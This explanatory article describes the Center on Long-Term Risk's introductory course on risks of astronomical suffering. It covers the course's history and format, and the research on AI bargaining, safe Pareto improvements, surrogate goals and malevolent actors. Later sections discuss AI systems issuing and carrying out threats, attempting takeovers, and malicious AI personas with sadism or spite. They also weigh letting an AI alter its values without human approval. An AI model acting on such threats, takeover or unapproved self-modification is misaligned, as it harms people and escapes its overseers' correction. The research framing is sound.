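# The Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory program on risks of astronomical suffering

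## What the program is, how it runs and how it has changed

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, runs a short online reading course on how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on an astronomical scale and what might prevent it. Participants read set texts each week and meet in groups to discuss them. CLR has run the program since 2021, first as the intro seminars, then as the S-Risk Intro Fellowship from 2022, the Foundations Course from late 2024 and the Fundamentals Program from early 2026. The current round runs from 20 November to 21 December 2026, according to CLR's *CLR Fundamentals Program* page.

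### What counts as an s-risk

"S-risk" is short for "risk of astronomical suffering". The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) coined the term in 2016, when it was called the Foundational Research Institute. A footnote in CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) defines s-risks technically as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering.

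The second part of the definition sets a very high bar, because it compares a catastrophe with all the suffering expected over the whole future, which may hold far more sentient beings than Earth does today. In CLR's introductory article, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni offers factory farming as the closest precedent, since this single development plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, with about 70 billion land animals killed a year by 2020. Even so, DiGiovanni calls catastrophes on the scale of an s-risk unprecedented. The threshold also depends on one's forecast, so someone who expects more future suffering would count only a larger catastrophe as an s-risk.

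In one of DiGiovanni's scenarios, an s-risk comes about without anyone wanting it. A spacefaring civilization wants to predict which other intelligent species it might meet, so that it can avoid harmful encounters. It simulates the evolution of life on many kinds of planet in great detail, because detail improves the forecasts. With enough detail, the simulated animals may be sentient, and then generation after generation of them goes through the competition and suffering that evolution involves. The civilization doesn't intervene, because that would take time and make the simulation less faithful. The scenario assumes that digital minds can suffer, which DiGiovanni notes is philosophically controversial.

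DiGiovanni classifies this as an "incidental" s-risk, a side effect of pursuing some other goal. "Agential" s-risks come from beings who cause suffering on purpose, out of cruelty or as a tactic in a conflict, and "natural" s-risks happen with no agent involved. CLR's course has mostly dealt with agential s-risks.

Extinction leaves nobody to suffer, while an s-risk generally requires a future with a great many minds, so preventing one does not necessarily prevent the other. A civilization that survives and spreads through space gains the means to cause suffering on a vast scale, and an AI that obeys its owner could serve a cruel owner. DiGiovanni concludes that solving AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

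Existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of what civilization could have become. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a conference talk, treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, with one possible exception: a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard that as civilization reaching its full potential, so it would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

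DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Whether to work on them anyway depends partly on how much weight one gives to suffering and partly on practical questions, such as whether it is easier to make progress on a neglected problem.

### The organization

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says on its *About us* page that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, other animals and possible artificial minds, and that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. CLR grew out of a Swiss student group that started in 2011. Its *Transparency* page dates its founding to July 2013, when volunteers did all the work. For years it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity named for the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. CLR moved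 from Berlin to London in 2019 and became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. Its money comes from individual donors and from institutions including Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk now has two research streams. The empirical stream, called Model Personas, studies how bundles of character traits arise in language models and carry over to new situations. The conceptual stream studies safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, however they would have bargained otherwise.

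### How a round runs

Participants first fill in an application form. The deadline for the current round was 16 November, though CLR invited people who would miss it to get in touch anyway. From 2021 to early 2024, CLR also said it might interview some applicants for 10 to 15 minutes. Its later announcements do not mention interviews.

CLR then divides the participants into cohorts, which meet weekly at times that depend on members' availability. Most cohorts in the current round were due to start in the week of 23 November. CLR estimates that the program takes around five hours a week in total.

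That is the whole public description for 2026. The descriptions of earlier rounds were more detailed. The Center on Long-Term Risk announced the first round as a weekend event on Zoom, rather than a weekly course, on 20 and 21 February 2021, with staff talks, discussion groups and one-to-one calls. Participants were to read around 60 pages beforehand.

A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned a weekly format for the 2022 fellowship. It was to include six weeks of reading and group sessions, one-to-one calls each week between participants and people working on s-risks, and concrete advice on how participants could contribute through their careers.

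CLR described the early 2024 fellowship more fully than any other. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023), each week had its own topic. Participants read the background material in their own time, then joined a one-hour Zoom discussion with their cohort and CLR staff. When the topic was close to a CLR researcher's own work, that researcher joined to answer questions and help run the discussion. S-risk researchers also gave separate talks, and participants could book personal career calls. For the last week, each cohort chose its topic from a list CLR had drawn up.

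CLR still advertises the cohorts, weekly readings and weekly meetings. The researcher talks, the staff calls and the cohort's choice of a final topic are no longer on the program page. CLR may still offer some of them, since the 2026 page is short and does not even give the length of a meeting. The page also leaves out the option, available in the Foundations Course, to take the course without joining the discussion calls. Outside the course, CLR offers career calls to anyone who registers an interest.

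### The rounds so far, and the gaps between them

The table lists every round CLR has announced. Where CLR has not confirmed the dates afterwards, they are the planned ones.

| Name | Dates | Length | Hours per week | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro Seminar (first) | 20–21 February 2021 | One weekend | Does not apply; about 60 pages of reading beforehand | About 15 |
| Intro Seminar (second) | March 2021 | Not published | Not published | About 15 |
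| S-Risk Intro Fellowship | February to March 2022 | Six weeks | 3–5 | 14, in two groups of seven |
| S-Risk Intro Fellowship | January to February 2024 | Six weeks | 3–5 | Not published |
| Foundations Course | 9 December 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Four weeks, plus a two-week break | Not published | Not published |
| Fundamentals Program | Late January to about 1 March 2026 | About five weeks | About 5 | Not published |
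| Fundamentals Program | 20 November to 21 December 2026 | About a month | About 5 | Not published |

The dates for early 2026 are vague because the weekdays and dates in the announcement don't match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gave them as Monday 25 January and Friday 1 March, but both were Sundays.

The participant numbers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* and its annual review for 2022 add up to about 44 people over two years. There is no public count for later years. CLR has described the growth of its community as modest, and in 2022 it said that its caution in communicating about s-risks limits its means of outreach. Participants rated the early rounds highly in CLR's own surveys.

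CLR called the early 2024 round its "second-ever" intro fellowship, though it is fourth in the table. CLR's count is correct if it covers only rounds named "fellowship" and treats the two parallel groups of 2022 as one, although CLR's 2022 review counted those groups as two fellowships. The weekend seminars of 2021 belong to the series even though CLR left them out of that count, because they had the same audience and much the same subject matter.

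Nearly two years passed between the 2022 and 2024 fellowships. CLR had hoped to hold one in 2023 if it could raise the money, but a funding shortfall had already made it cut that year's budget by 30%. Then the people who ran its community programs left. Clifton (2023), writing as CLR's executive director, blamed slow progress on those departures and on uncertain funding, which kept CLR from hiring a replacement immediately. The new community manager, Winston Oswald-Drummond, had just started as of December 2023.

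A second round of the Foundations Course in spring 2025 seemed likely when James Faville (2024) introduced the new format for CLR in *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* still included one, but it did not happen, which left another gap in the program. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) records only the end of the first Foundations Course and attributes the year's limited activity to staff departures in 2024 and 2025. CLR kept up the work it considered essential, such as career calls, and did less of the broader community work.

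The review does not identify the departures that hurt the course, but the leadership changes are documented. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, after coming to believe that nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks lower or raise total suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) named Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor as successors. Cook, who had been leading the community team and had just overseen the redesign of the introductory program, now had an organization to manage. Taylor left at the end of August to work on other long-term priorities, according to *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025). At the end of 2025, CLR was planning to hire a community coordinator.

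### The seminars that were meant to follow

The 2024 redesign was supposed to produce two programs. The old Intro Fellowship had mixed introductory and more advanced material. Faville planned to put the introductory material into the Foundations Course and create S-Risk Seminars for people who had finished it or already knew as much. The seminars would go deeper and might require specialist skills. Likely subjects were AI governance from an s-risk perspective, malevolence and fanaticism, game theory applied to AI conflict, and how to reason about s-risks under uncertainty. CLR was weighing a course of three to six weeks against intensive events of a few days.

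There is no public sign that any seminar took place. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR S-Risk Seminars* page describes the format as still undecided and only lets visitors register interest. CLR's 2025 review lists no seminar among that year's community activities, and the current Fundamentals Program page doesn't mention the seminars. CLR usually lists its events in its annual reviews, so a seminar held in 2025 would probably have appeared there.

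CLR shortened the introduction from six weeks to four, and the advanced half never followed. In August 2026, CLR launched a separate four-week course on SPIs, which covers part of what the game theory seminar might have covered. But that course requires no earlier contact with CLR's research, so it is more a second entry point than a sequel.

### Whom CLR wants, and where it sends everyone else

CLR intends the course mainly for two groups. The first is people who want to reduce s-risks through the areas CLR works on and are seriously considering making that a career priority. The second is people who already work in a neighboring field, such as AI governance or alignment, and would like to reduce s-risks through that work. CLR offers these groups as a guide and says there may be more idiosyncratic reasons to apply. It also recommends the course, but does not require it, for people who want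 to apply for its Summer Research Fellowship, a paid research placement.

The intended audience has changed slightly. The seminars and fellowships were for "effective altruists", and CLR thought they would be most useful to people who had talked with its staff about s-risks for less than ten hours. CLR kept the ten-hour guideline on its *CLR Foundations Course* page but dropped the reference to effective altruists. In 2026, neither appears. Since late 2024, CLR has added a note that it helps to have some familiarity with the debate about AI safety and transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI capable enough to radically change civilization's course.

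CLR recommends that people interested in s-risks outside its priorities consider the S-risk Introductory Fellowship run by the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate organization. According to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, CRS studies ethical views that might put more weight on s-risks and practical ways to reduce them, while CLR concentrates on s-risks that could arise from AI.

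The courses differ in a similar way. In a comment on the 2024 announcement, Jakub Krys asked whether somebody who had done the CRS fellowship could skip the Foundations Course and go straight to the seminars. Faville said no, because the CRS fellowship does not cover some of the risks CLR prioritizes in enough detail. Faville called the two courses "pretty complementary". CLR's would mostly discuss a few specific risks and would not spend significant time on the CRS fellowship's focus, which is a broad overview of s-risks and the reasons for prioritizing them.

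That answer is CLR's most useful guidance for anyone choosing between the two programs. CRS makes the case for people who are not yet convinced that s-risks deserve attention, and CLR is unlikely to spend much time on it. Taking the CRS program first and then CLR's would have been difficult in early 2026, because the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) scheduled its second six-week fellowship to begin in early February, when CLR's round had barely started.

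CLR's choice of "a few specific risks" is a judgment call. A commenter on the announcement for the 2024 fellowship asked why it centered on AI conflict and malevolent actors when others had argued that "near misses" were among the most likely s-risks from AI. In a near miss, developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values, but a small error makes it pursue what they wanted it to avoid. CLR replied that its best guess was that such scenarios are significantly less likely than other s-risks of comparable scale, and the course reflects that estimate.

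CLR refers people interested in existential risks from AI more generally to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The subject matter is quite different from that of CLR's program. In autumn 2025, TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, used a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. Its eight weeks covered how language models work, training on human or AI feedback, ways of supervising AI systems, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), technical governance, and how to contribute to the field. No weekly heading was about conflict between AI systems or cruel people gaining control of them. Still, a graduate of such a course would start CLR's program with the background that CLR says is helpful.

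### What is public about the syllabus

A reader of the 2022 announcement asked whether a syllabus was available, and no reply appears under the question. CLR's program pages and announcements do not include a week-by-week syllabus or a reading list for any round since.

CLR publishes a list of the program's topics, which has grown over time. Until early 2024 the two main topics were conflict involving transformative AI and risks from malevolent actors. The Foundations Course expanded the list to multiagent AI safety (how several AI systems behave toward one another), AI governance, epistemology, malevolent or fanatical actors, and macrostrategy (the study of which s-risks matter most and what would reduce them without backfiring). In 2026 CLR put its own recent research first, namely Model Personas, macrostrategy, SPIs and multiagent safety, and described governance, epistemology and malevolent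 actors as other relevant areas. CLR has published articles and research agendas on each topic, but outsiders cannot tell which of these the participants read or how much of the month each topic gets.

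## What participants learn about conflict between AI systems

CLR does not publish the introductory program's syllabus, but its articles and research agendas explain in detail how it thinks about conflict between AI systems. They start from a broad notion of bargaining. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni applies the word to any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, automated trading, and diplomacy between countries' AI projects.

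AI conflict occurs when bargaining between AIs fails destructively, for example when two AIs go to war or one carries out a threat. This can lead to s-risks because a threat works by targeting what the other side cares about. If an AI cares about the welfare of people or animals, a rival can threaten to make a great many of them suffer.

### Why capable agents might fight

Fighting uses up resources that the two sides could have shared, so in principle some peaceful division would leave both better off. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discuss problems of information and commitment that can prevent such a deal.

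A made-up case shows the information problem. Two AIs dispute 100 units of some resource. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A knows it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 70 from war and won't settle for less. B thinks the chances are even, so it expects 40 from war and won't give up more than 60. No division satisfies both, so they fight. If B knew the truth, it would expect only 10 from war, and both would accept any deal that gave A between 70 and 90. A can announce its strength, but it would have reason to say the same if it were weak, and real proof might reveal military secrets.

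Two sides with full information may still fight. Suppose each has an even chance of winning today, but both know that A's chance will rise to 80% next year. A promises to leave B 45 units for good, which is better than the 40 B expects from fighting now. But next year A could demand all but 10 units, and B would do no better by refusing. Unless A can bind itself to its promise, B does better to attack today.

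AI systems might be able to make binding promises more easily than people can, for instance by handing a task to a subagent whose instructions the other side can inspect. That would help in the second case, but it also creates a danger that Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents that choose actions for their consequences may want to commit as early as possible, and committing too early can end in disaster. The first side to make an irrevocable demand forces the other to either give way or fight. Kokotajlo first posted the claims as "weakly held" but by September 2020 considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

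DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by CLR in April 2026, gives a simple example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each could avoid incompatible demands by committing to 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment, but an AI might leave out that exception if it expects rivals to exploit it by demanding more.

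### Whether aligned or very capable AI would avoid conflict anyway

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that ordinary alignment work may not be enough to prevent ruinous wars between AI systems, even though an AI that does what its overseers want would presumably avoid a war they don't want. Developers might lock in a design that cannot solve the information and commitment problems, even if the AI is aligned. An AI might also misunderstand its overseers' preferences when a catastrophe has left them unable to correct it. The argument covers only wars the overseers would not endorse. If they want the war, the problem is their motives, and better bargaining technology won't solve it.

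The other form of the objection relies on capability. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an AI could escape the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the author found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposed solution might have a more modest use, preventing disaster when two sides race and their demands overlap slightly.

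A related proposal is to adopt a policy that makes threats unprofitable, so that no sensible rival would make one. This works if the rival knows about the policy before it commits to a threat. A rival that guessed wrong and has already committed will carry out the threat anyway. The disagreement is therefore about what each side knows when it commits, and general intelligence may not settle that.

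CLR's reply to the capability objection is mostly about timing. DiGiovanni doubts that general progress in AI will automatically produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. Even if it eventually does, people or less capable AIs may have made irreversible decisions by then. This seems right, but it shows only that conflict is possible, and CLR does not give a probability.

### Safe Pareto improvements

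CLR's preferred remedy is to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails, without trying to resolve the dispute. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes certain to be Pareto improvements even when nobody can predict how the bargaining will go.

In the main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can raise an army or send only its leader. When both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war if both have armies, but there is no war if both sent only their leaders. A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is the better choice whatever the other side does.

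The countries leave the decision to representatives whose judgment they trust but cannot predict. They can, however, give the representatives public, binding instructions:

1. Do not raise an army. Choose only between demanding the desert and refraining.
2. Treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war.
3. Follow the first two instructions only if the other country has given its representative the same ones.

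The third instruction stops either country from sending an army against a neighbor that has disarmed. These instructions leave the structure of the game unchanged, so the representatives should demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have with an army. But when both demand it, nobody goes to war.

The formal definition is short. Let Γ be the original game, and let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play it. Let Γˢ be a version with fewer available actions, different payoffs for the representatives, or both. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

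u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u lists the original players' own payoffs and the inequality holds for every player. The new payoffs are only instructions to the representatives, and the countries still judge the result by what they really care about.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the representatives to prove that something is an SPI. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their play. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Sometimes the actions can be paired in more than one way, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025)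 requires only that at least one pairing match the outcome of the first game to that of the second.

These assumptions are weak, but finding an SPI can still be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large games. The problem becomes tractable if the players can invent new actions and attach any achievable payoffs to them.

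A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. DiGiovanni defines it as a change to an agent's preferences that makes the agent dislike, for its own sake, a further outcome that can be caused without harming its original goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

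The makers of an AI that protects a city could also give it a strong dislike of anyone smashing a certain worthless crystal. An extortionist who would have threatened the city can now threaten the crystal, and the AI gives in just as often as it would have for the city. If the threat against the crystal is slightly easier to carry out, the extortionist has a reason to switch. If the AI then refuses and the extortionist follows through, the crystal is smashed and the city is unharmed.

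With a surrogate goal, only the target of the threat has to change. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) "unilateral" when every player but one keeps its original actions and payoffs. DiGiovanni says the surrogate goal is only approximately an SPI, because a threat that is easier to carry out might lead the extortionist to demand very slightly more.

### Why the demands must stay the same

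The following illustration is not course material. Two agents have 10 units to divide, and each independently demands either 6 or 4 with equal probability. If both demand 6, they clash and each loses 20. Otherwise, each gets what it demands. The four combinations are equally likely, so each agent's expected payoff is (−20 + 6 + 4 + 4) / 4 = −1.5.

If each agent instead loses only 2 in a clash and their demands stay the same, each has an expected payoff of (−2 + 6 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3. Neither agent does worse in any of the four combinations of demands, so the change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

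But the lower penalty might make both agents bolder. If both now always demand 6, they always clash and each gets −2, which is worse than the −1.5 they started with.

A smaller shift in behavior can also cancel the benefit of a lower penalty. Suppose each agent demands 6 just often enough that the other does equally well by demanding 6 or 4, which is an equilibrium of this game. Each agent then demands 6 one time in 13 if the penalty is 20, and one time in four if it is 2. Demanding 4 always yields 4, so each agent's expected payoff is 4 with either penalty. The lower penalty makes each clash less harmful, but clashes become frequent enough to offset this.

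The agents therefore have to bargain as if they would still lose 20 in a clash. The formal definition doesn't refer to demands, but its guarantee fails if demands change freely: two agents who would each have asked for 4 and received it could both ask for 6 and end up with −2. DiGiovanni calls the required property "demand preservation" and points out that lower demands would also be a problem, since they would make an agent easier to exploit.

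### What later work adds

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the players cannot or will not put probabilities on what their representatives will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study agents that do assign these probabilities and act on them. They also define SPIs more generally. In the 2024 version of the paper, an SPI is any transformation of the agents' strategies that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

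Their main construction is renegotiation. Each agent submits a program that bargains as it would have otherwise. If the programs reach a destructive outcome and both allow renegotiation, they propose less harmful alternatives and adopt one they agree on. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they still make these incompatible demands and fight, but the fight is much less destructive because each attempts a takeover without any doomsday device.

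The paper also gives conditions under which each agent would choose such an arrangement for its own benefit. Under those conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. In the ten-unit example, giving in to a demand for 6 leaves 4, so each agent would get at least 4 even after a clash.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) address a more basic limitation, that many games have no SPI of the original kind, by letting players use side payments. In one example, a version of Chicken, each driver can dare or swerve, and the second driver can also concede, but would never do so by default. The players commit in advance to what each result of a symbolic game will mean, then play that game, for example by writing moves on paper.

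| Moves on paper (first driver, second driver) | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway toward 5, which leaves the strategic structure unchanged, so the drivers should choose as before. In the second row, for example, the second driver concedes, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and the first driver then hands over 3, leaving 5 and 3.

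Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outside party a contract that pays according to the result of the symbolic game. With these contracts, SPIs exist in almost every game whose total payoff isn't fixed. In randomly generated games, the new methods, particularly payments, produced SPIs much more often than earlier ones. The results show how widely SPIs could apply if players can make binding joint commitments, but they don't make those commitments easier to trust.

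### Would anyone trust an SPI, and would AIs use one?

By definition, everyone gains if everyone uses the same SPI, but each agent must still want to take part. DiGiovanni gives several reasons an agent might refuse. It might fear that others, whether or not they take part themselves, will bargain harder once they know it accepts softer outcomes. The agents might also insist on different SPIs, which would recreate the original dispute.

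The 2024 result addresses all of these, but only under assumptions that may not hold for real AI systems. It assumes that agents commit simultaneously, although an AI may well see a rival's commitment before making its own. It also requires each agent to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arose, which is difficult even if both can read the code. Finally, it assumes that agents don't expect to be worse off for offering an SPI. The argument for this is that a rival who bargained harder in response would lose the softer outcome, but a rival might respond only to whether an agent uses SPIs at all.

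Surrogate goals might avoid some of the verification problem, because outsiders would only need to check that the AI has the new goal and full control of the bargaining. However, the AI probably has to adopt the surrogate goal before any demands are made. An AI that already cares about the surrogate has no reason to provoke threats against it, but someone who makes demands beforehand can be reckless if they expect the threats to target something worthless, such as a crystal. Oesterheld raises a similar concern that people might make many decisions differently for years because they expect surrogate goals to protect them later.

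DiGiovanni distinguishes two tests for this kind of recklessness. "Participation independence" means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI. Researchers haven't settled whether the second test is necessary. If it is, developers would need to plan for SPIs much earlier.

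DiGiovanni says in the agenda that CLR expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default. The case for working on SPIs now is that AIs might still fail to use them, the stakes are very large, and a careless early rule could remove the option. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks an exception for surrogate goals when no human is reachable would solve this with little loss of safety.

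Attempts to promote SPIs could also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent part of 2025 studying when its own interventions might undermine SPIs. In the agenda, DiGiovanni cites the risk of large, harmful side effects as one reason to focus on models' narrow capability failures instead of broad patterns in how they bargain.

### The 2026 agenda and the tests of current models

The agenda grew partly out of a February 2026 workshop on what AI companies could do to make SPIs more likely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of unambiguously bad behavior in models. The agenda has three parts: testing current models, working out which early decisions would rule out SPIs, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI.

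The tests check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for one. They also check whether models fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, misunderstand the concept after reading an explanation, or reject it because of muddled reasoning about the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni planned to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. The next step would be to see whether a simple intervention, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improves its behavior.

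By summer the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The summer update announcing the report doesn't include model names or scores. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a separate guide that covers the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure. In it, DiGiovanni also invites collaborators to request access to a private code repository.

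The agenda records an informal impression that models available by April 2026 were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some tasks. DiGiovanni also expects clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how much today's models reveal about later ones. Even a worrying score would therefore be weak evidence about the AIs that CLR has in mind.

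### A separate course on SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk estimated in mid-2026 that the equivalent of only about 2.5 full-time people were working on SPIs. To bring more people in, it organized the SPI Fundamentals Program, an online course scheduled for 3 to 28 August 2026. Participants were to spend five to seven hours a week on readings, short exercises and Slack discussions, and DiGiovanni was to hold office hours. In the last week, participants could choose a conceptual or an empirical stream.

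An optional paid project was to follow from 31 August to 4 September. CLR suggested projects such as proposing a new test for models, criticizing SPI research written by a language model, and working out how a particular alignment technique could help implement SPIs. CLR planned to hire SPI researchers and described the course as a way for it and the participants to test their fit.

CLR publicly named some of the readings, which it did not do for the general program. The most formal were sections 1 to 4 of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper and the 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. CLR expected participants to have basic knowledge of game theory and AI safety, but not of very advanced mathematics.

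CLR also wanted applicants from neighboring fields, including cooperative AI, which studies how to help AI systems reach mutually beneficial outcomes with people and each other. SPIs already have some audience there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) lists a March seminar on them by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former CLR summer fellow. Cooperative AI is broader than CLR's specialty, and many of its questions, such as how to get AI agents to share a resource sensibly, don't involve threats.

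## What participants learn about malicious traits and setting priorities

AIs in a conflict might cause suffering as a tactic, even if all of them would have preferred a deal. CLR also worries about people and AIs that would cause suffering because they want to. The course readings on both topics are unpublished, but CLR's articles and agendas are public.

### Malevolent people

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, start from Hitler, Mao and Stalin, whose personalities seem to have had a good deal in common. They describe malevolence using four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

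- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with no concern for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt or empathy.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Most people have some of these traits to a small degree. The argument is about the few who have at least some of them to an extreme degree.

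Malevolent people often want power and may be good at getting it. In an unstable country, someone who won't betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage. Advanced technology could create new routes to power. The inner circle of an autocratic state might gain control of an AI that follows orders and use it to rule the world. A malevolent person might be among those whose feedback trains a powerful AI, or might be the first person whose brain scientists copy onto a computer. If technology also made a dictator immortal, nobody would be left to restrain any sadism.

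Althaus and Baumann also see dangers that fall short of someone ruling the world. Reckless leaders of an AI project might ignore warning signs, and people who are comfortable making threats are more likely to let a conflict escalate.

"Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors" mainly proposes developing tests of malevolence that a clever person can't fool, and using them when choosing people for very powerful positions. Questionnaires and interviews don't qualify, because the subject can lie. Former colleagues could rate the person instead, but a charming manipulator may have deceived them too. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would have to calibrate them on diagnosed psychopaths, most of whom have poor impulse control and were caught. The scans might therefore miss people who are cruel, patient and undiagnosed, who are probably the most dangerous.

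Even a good test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people if the trait is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag nine malevolent people and about 50 others. A government could also use an official test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

The other proposals are political and genetic. The political ones include stronger democracies, less polarization and a norm against malevolent leaders. The genetic ones apply only if parents start selecting embryos for personality or intelligence anyway. Althaus and Baumann would then want them to select against extreme dark traits. They think it is too early to advocate this publicly, and warn that even raising the idea might inspire misuse, such as breeding out rebelliousness.

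The historical argument is the weakest part of the case. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the correlation. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than leaders' personalities. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against such ideologies or for political stability. They point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This supports a role for personality, but we can't tell how large that role is from a handful of cases.

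The careers charity 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended" in *Risks from malevolent actors*. It thinks the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

### Why a malicious AI could be worse than an indifferent one

Althaus and Baumann also raised the possibility that AI could be malevolent. Cruelty presumably evolved in some humans because it helped them in certain situations, so training that rewards similar behavior might produce it in AI.

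Most discussions of misaligned AI concern a system that is indifferent to people and might kill them because they are in its way. Death ends suffering, so an AI that wanted to hurt people would have a reason to keep them alive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore singles out three traits that could motivate an AI to create harm: spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. CLR would prefer an indifferent misaligned AI to a malicious one, which it thinks could lead to outcomes "significantly worse than destruction of all value".

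Punitiveness may be the easiest of these traits for an AI to pick up from people, because it is so common in the human writing that models learn from. DiGiovanni notes that few humans want to increase suffering indiscriminately, but many feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires.

CLR studies these traits through "personas". *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated tendencies. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, in which some traits tend to occur together. Later training turns it into an assistant, largely by recombining characters it has already learned. If that training reinforces one trait of a character, the character's other traits may be strengthened too. In Anthropic's similar account, the "persona selection model", the assistant is one of many characters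 a language model can play.

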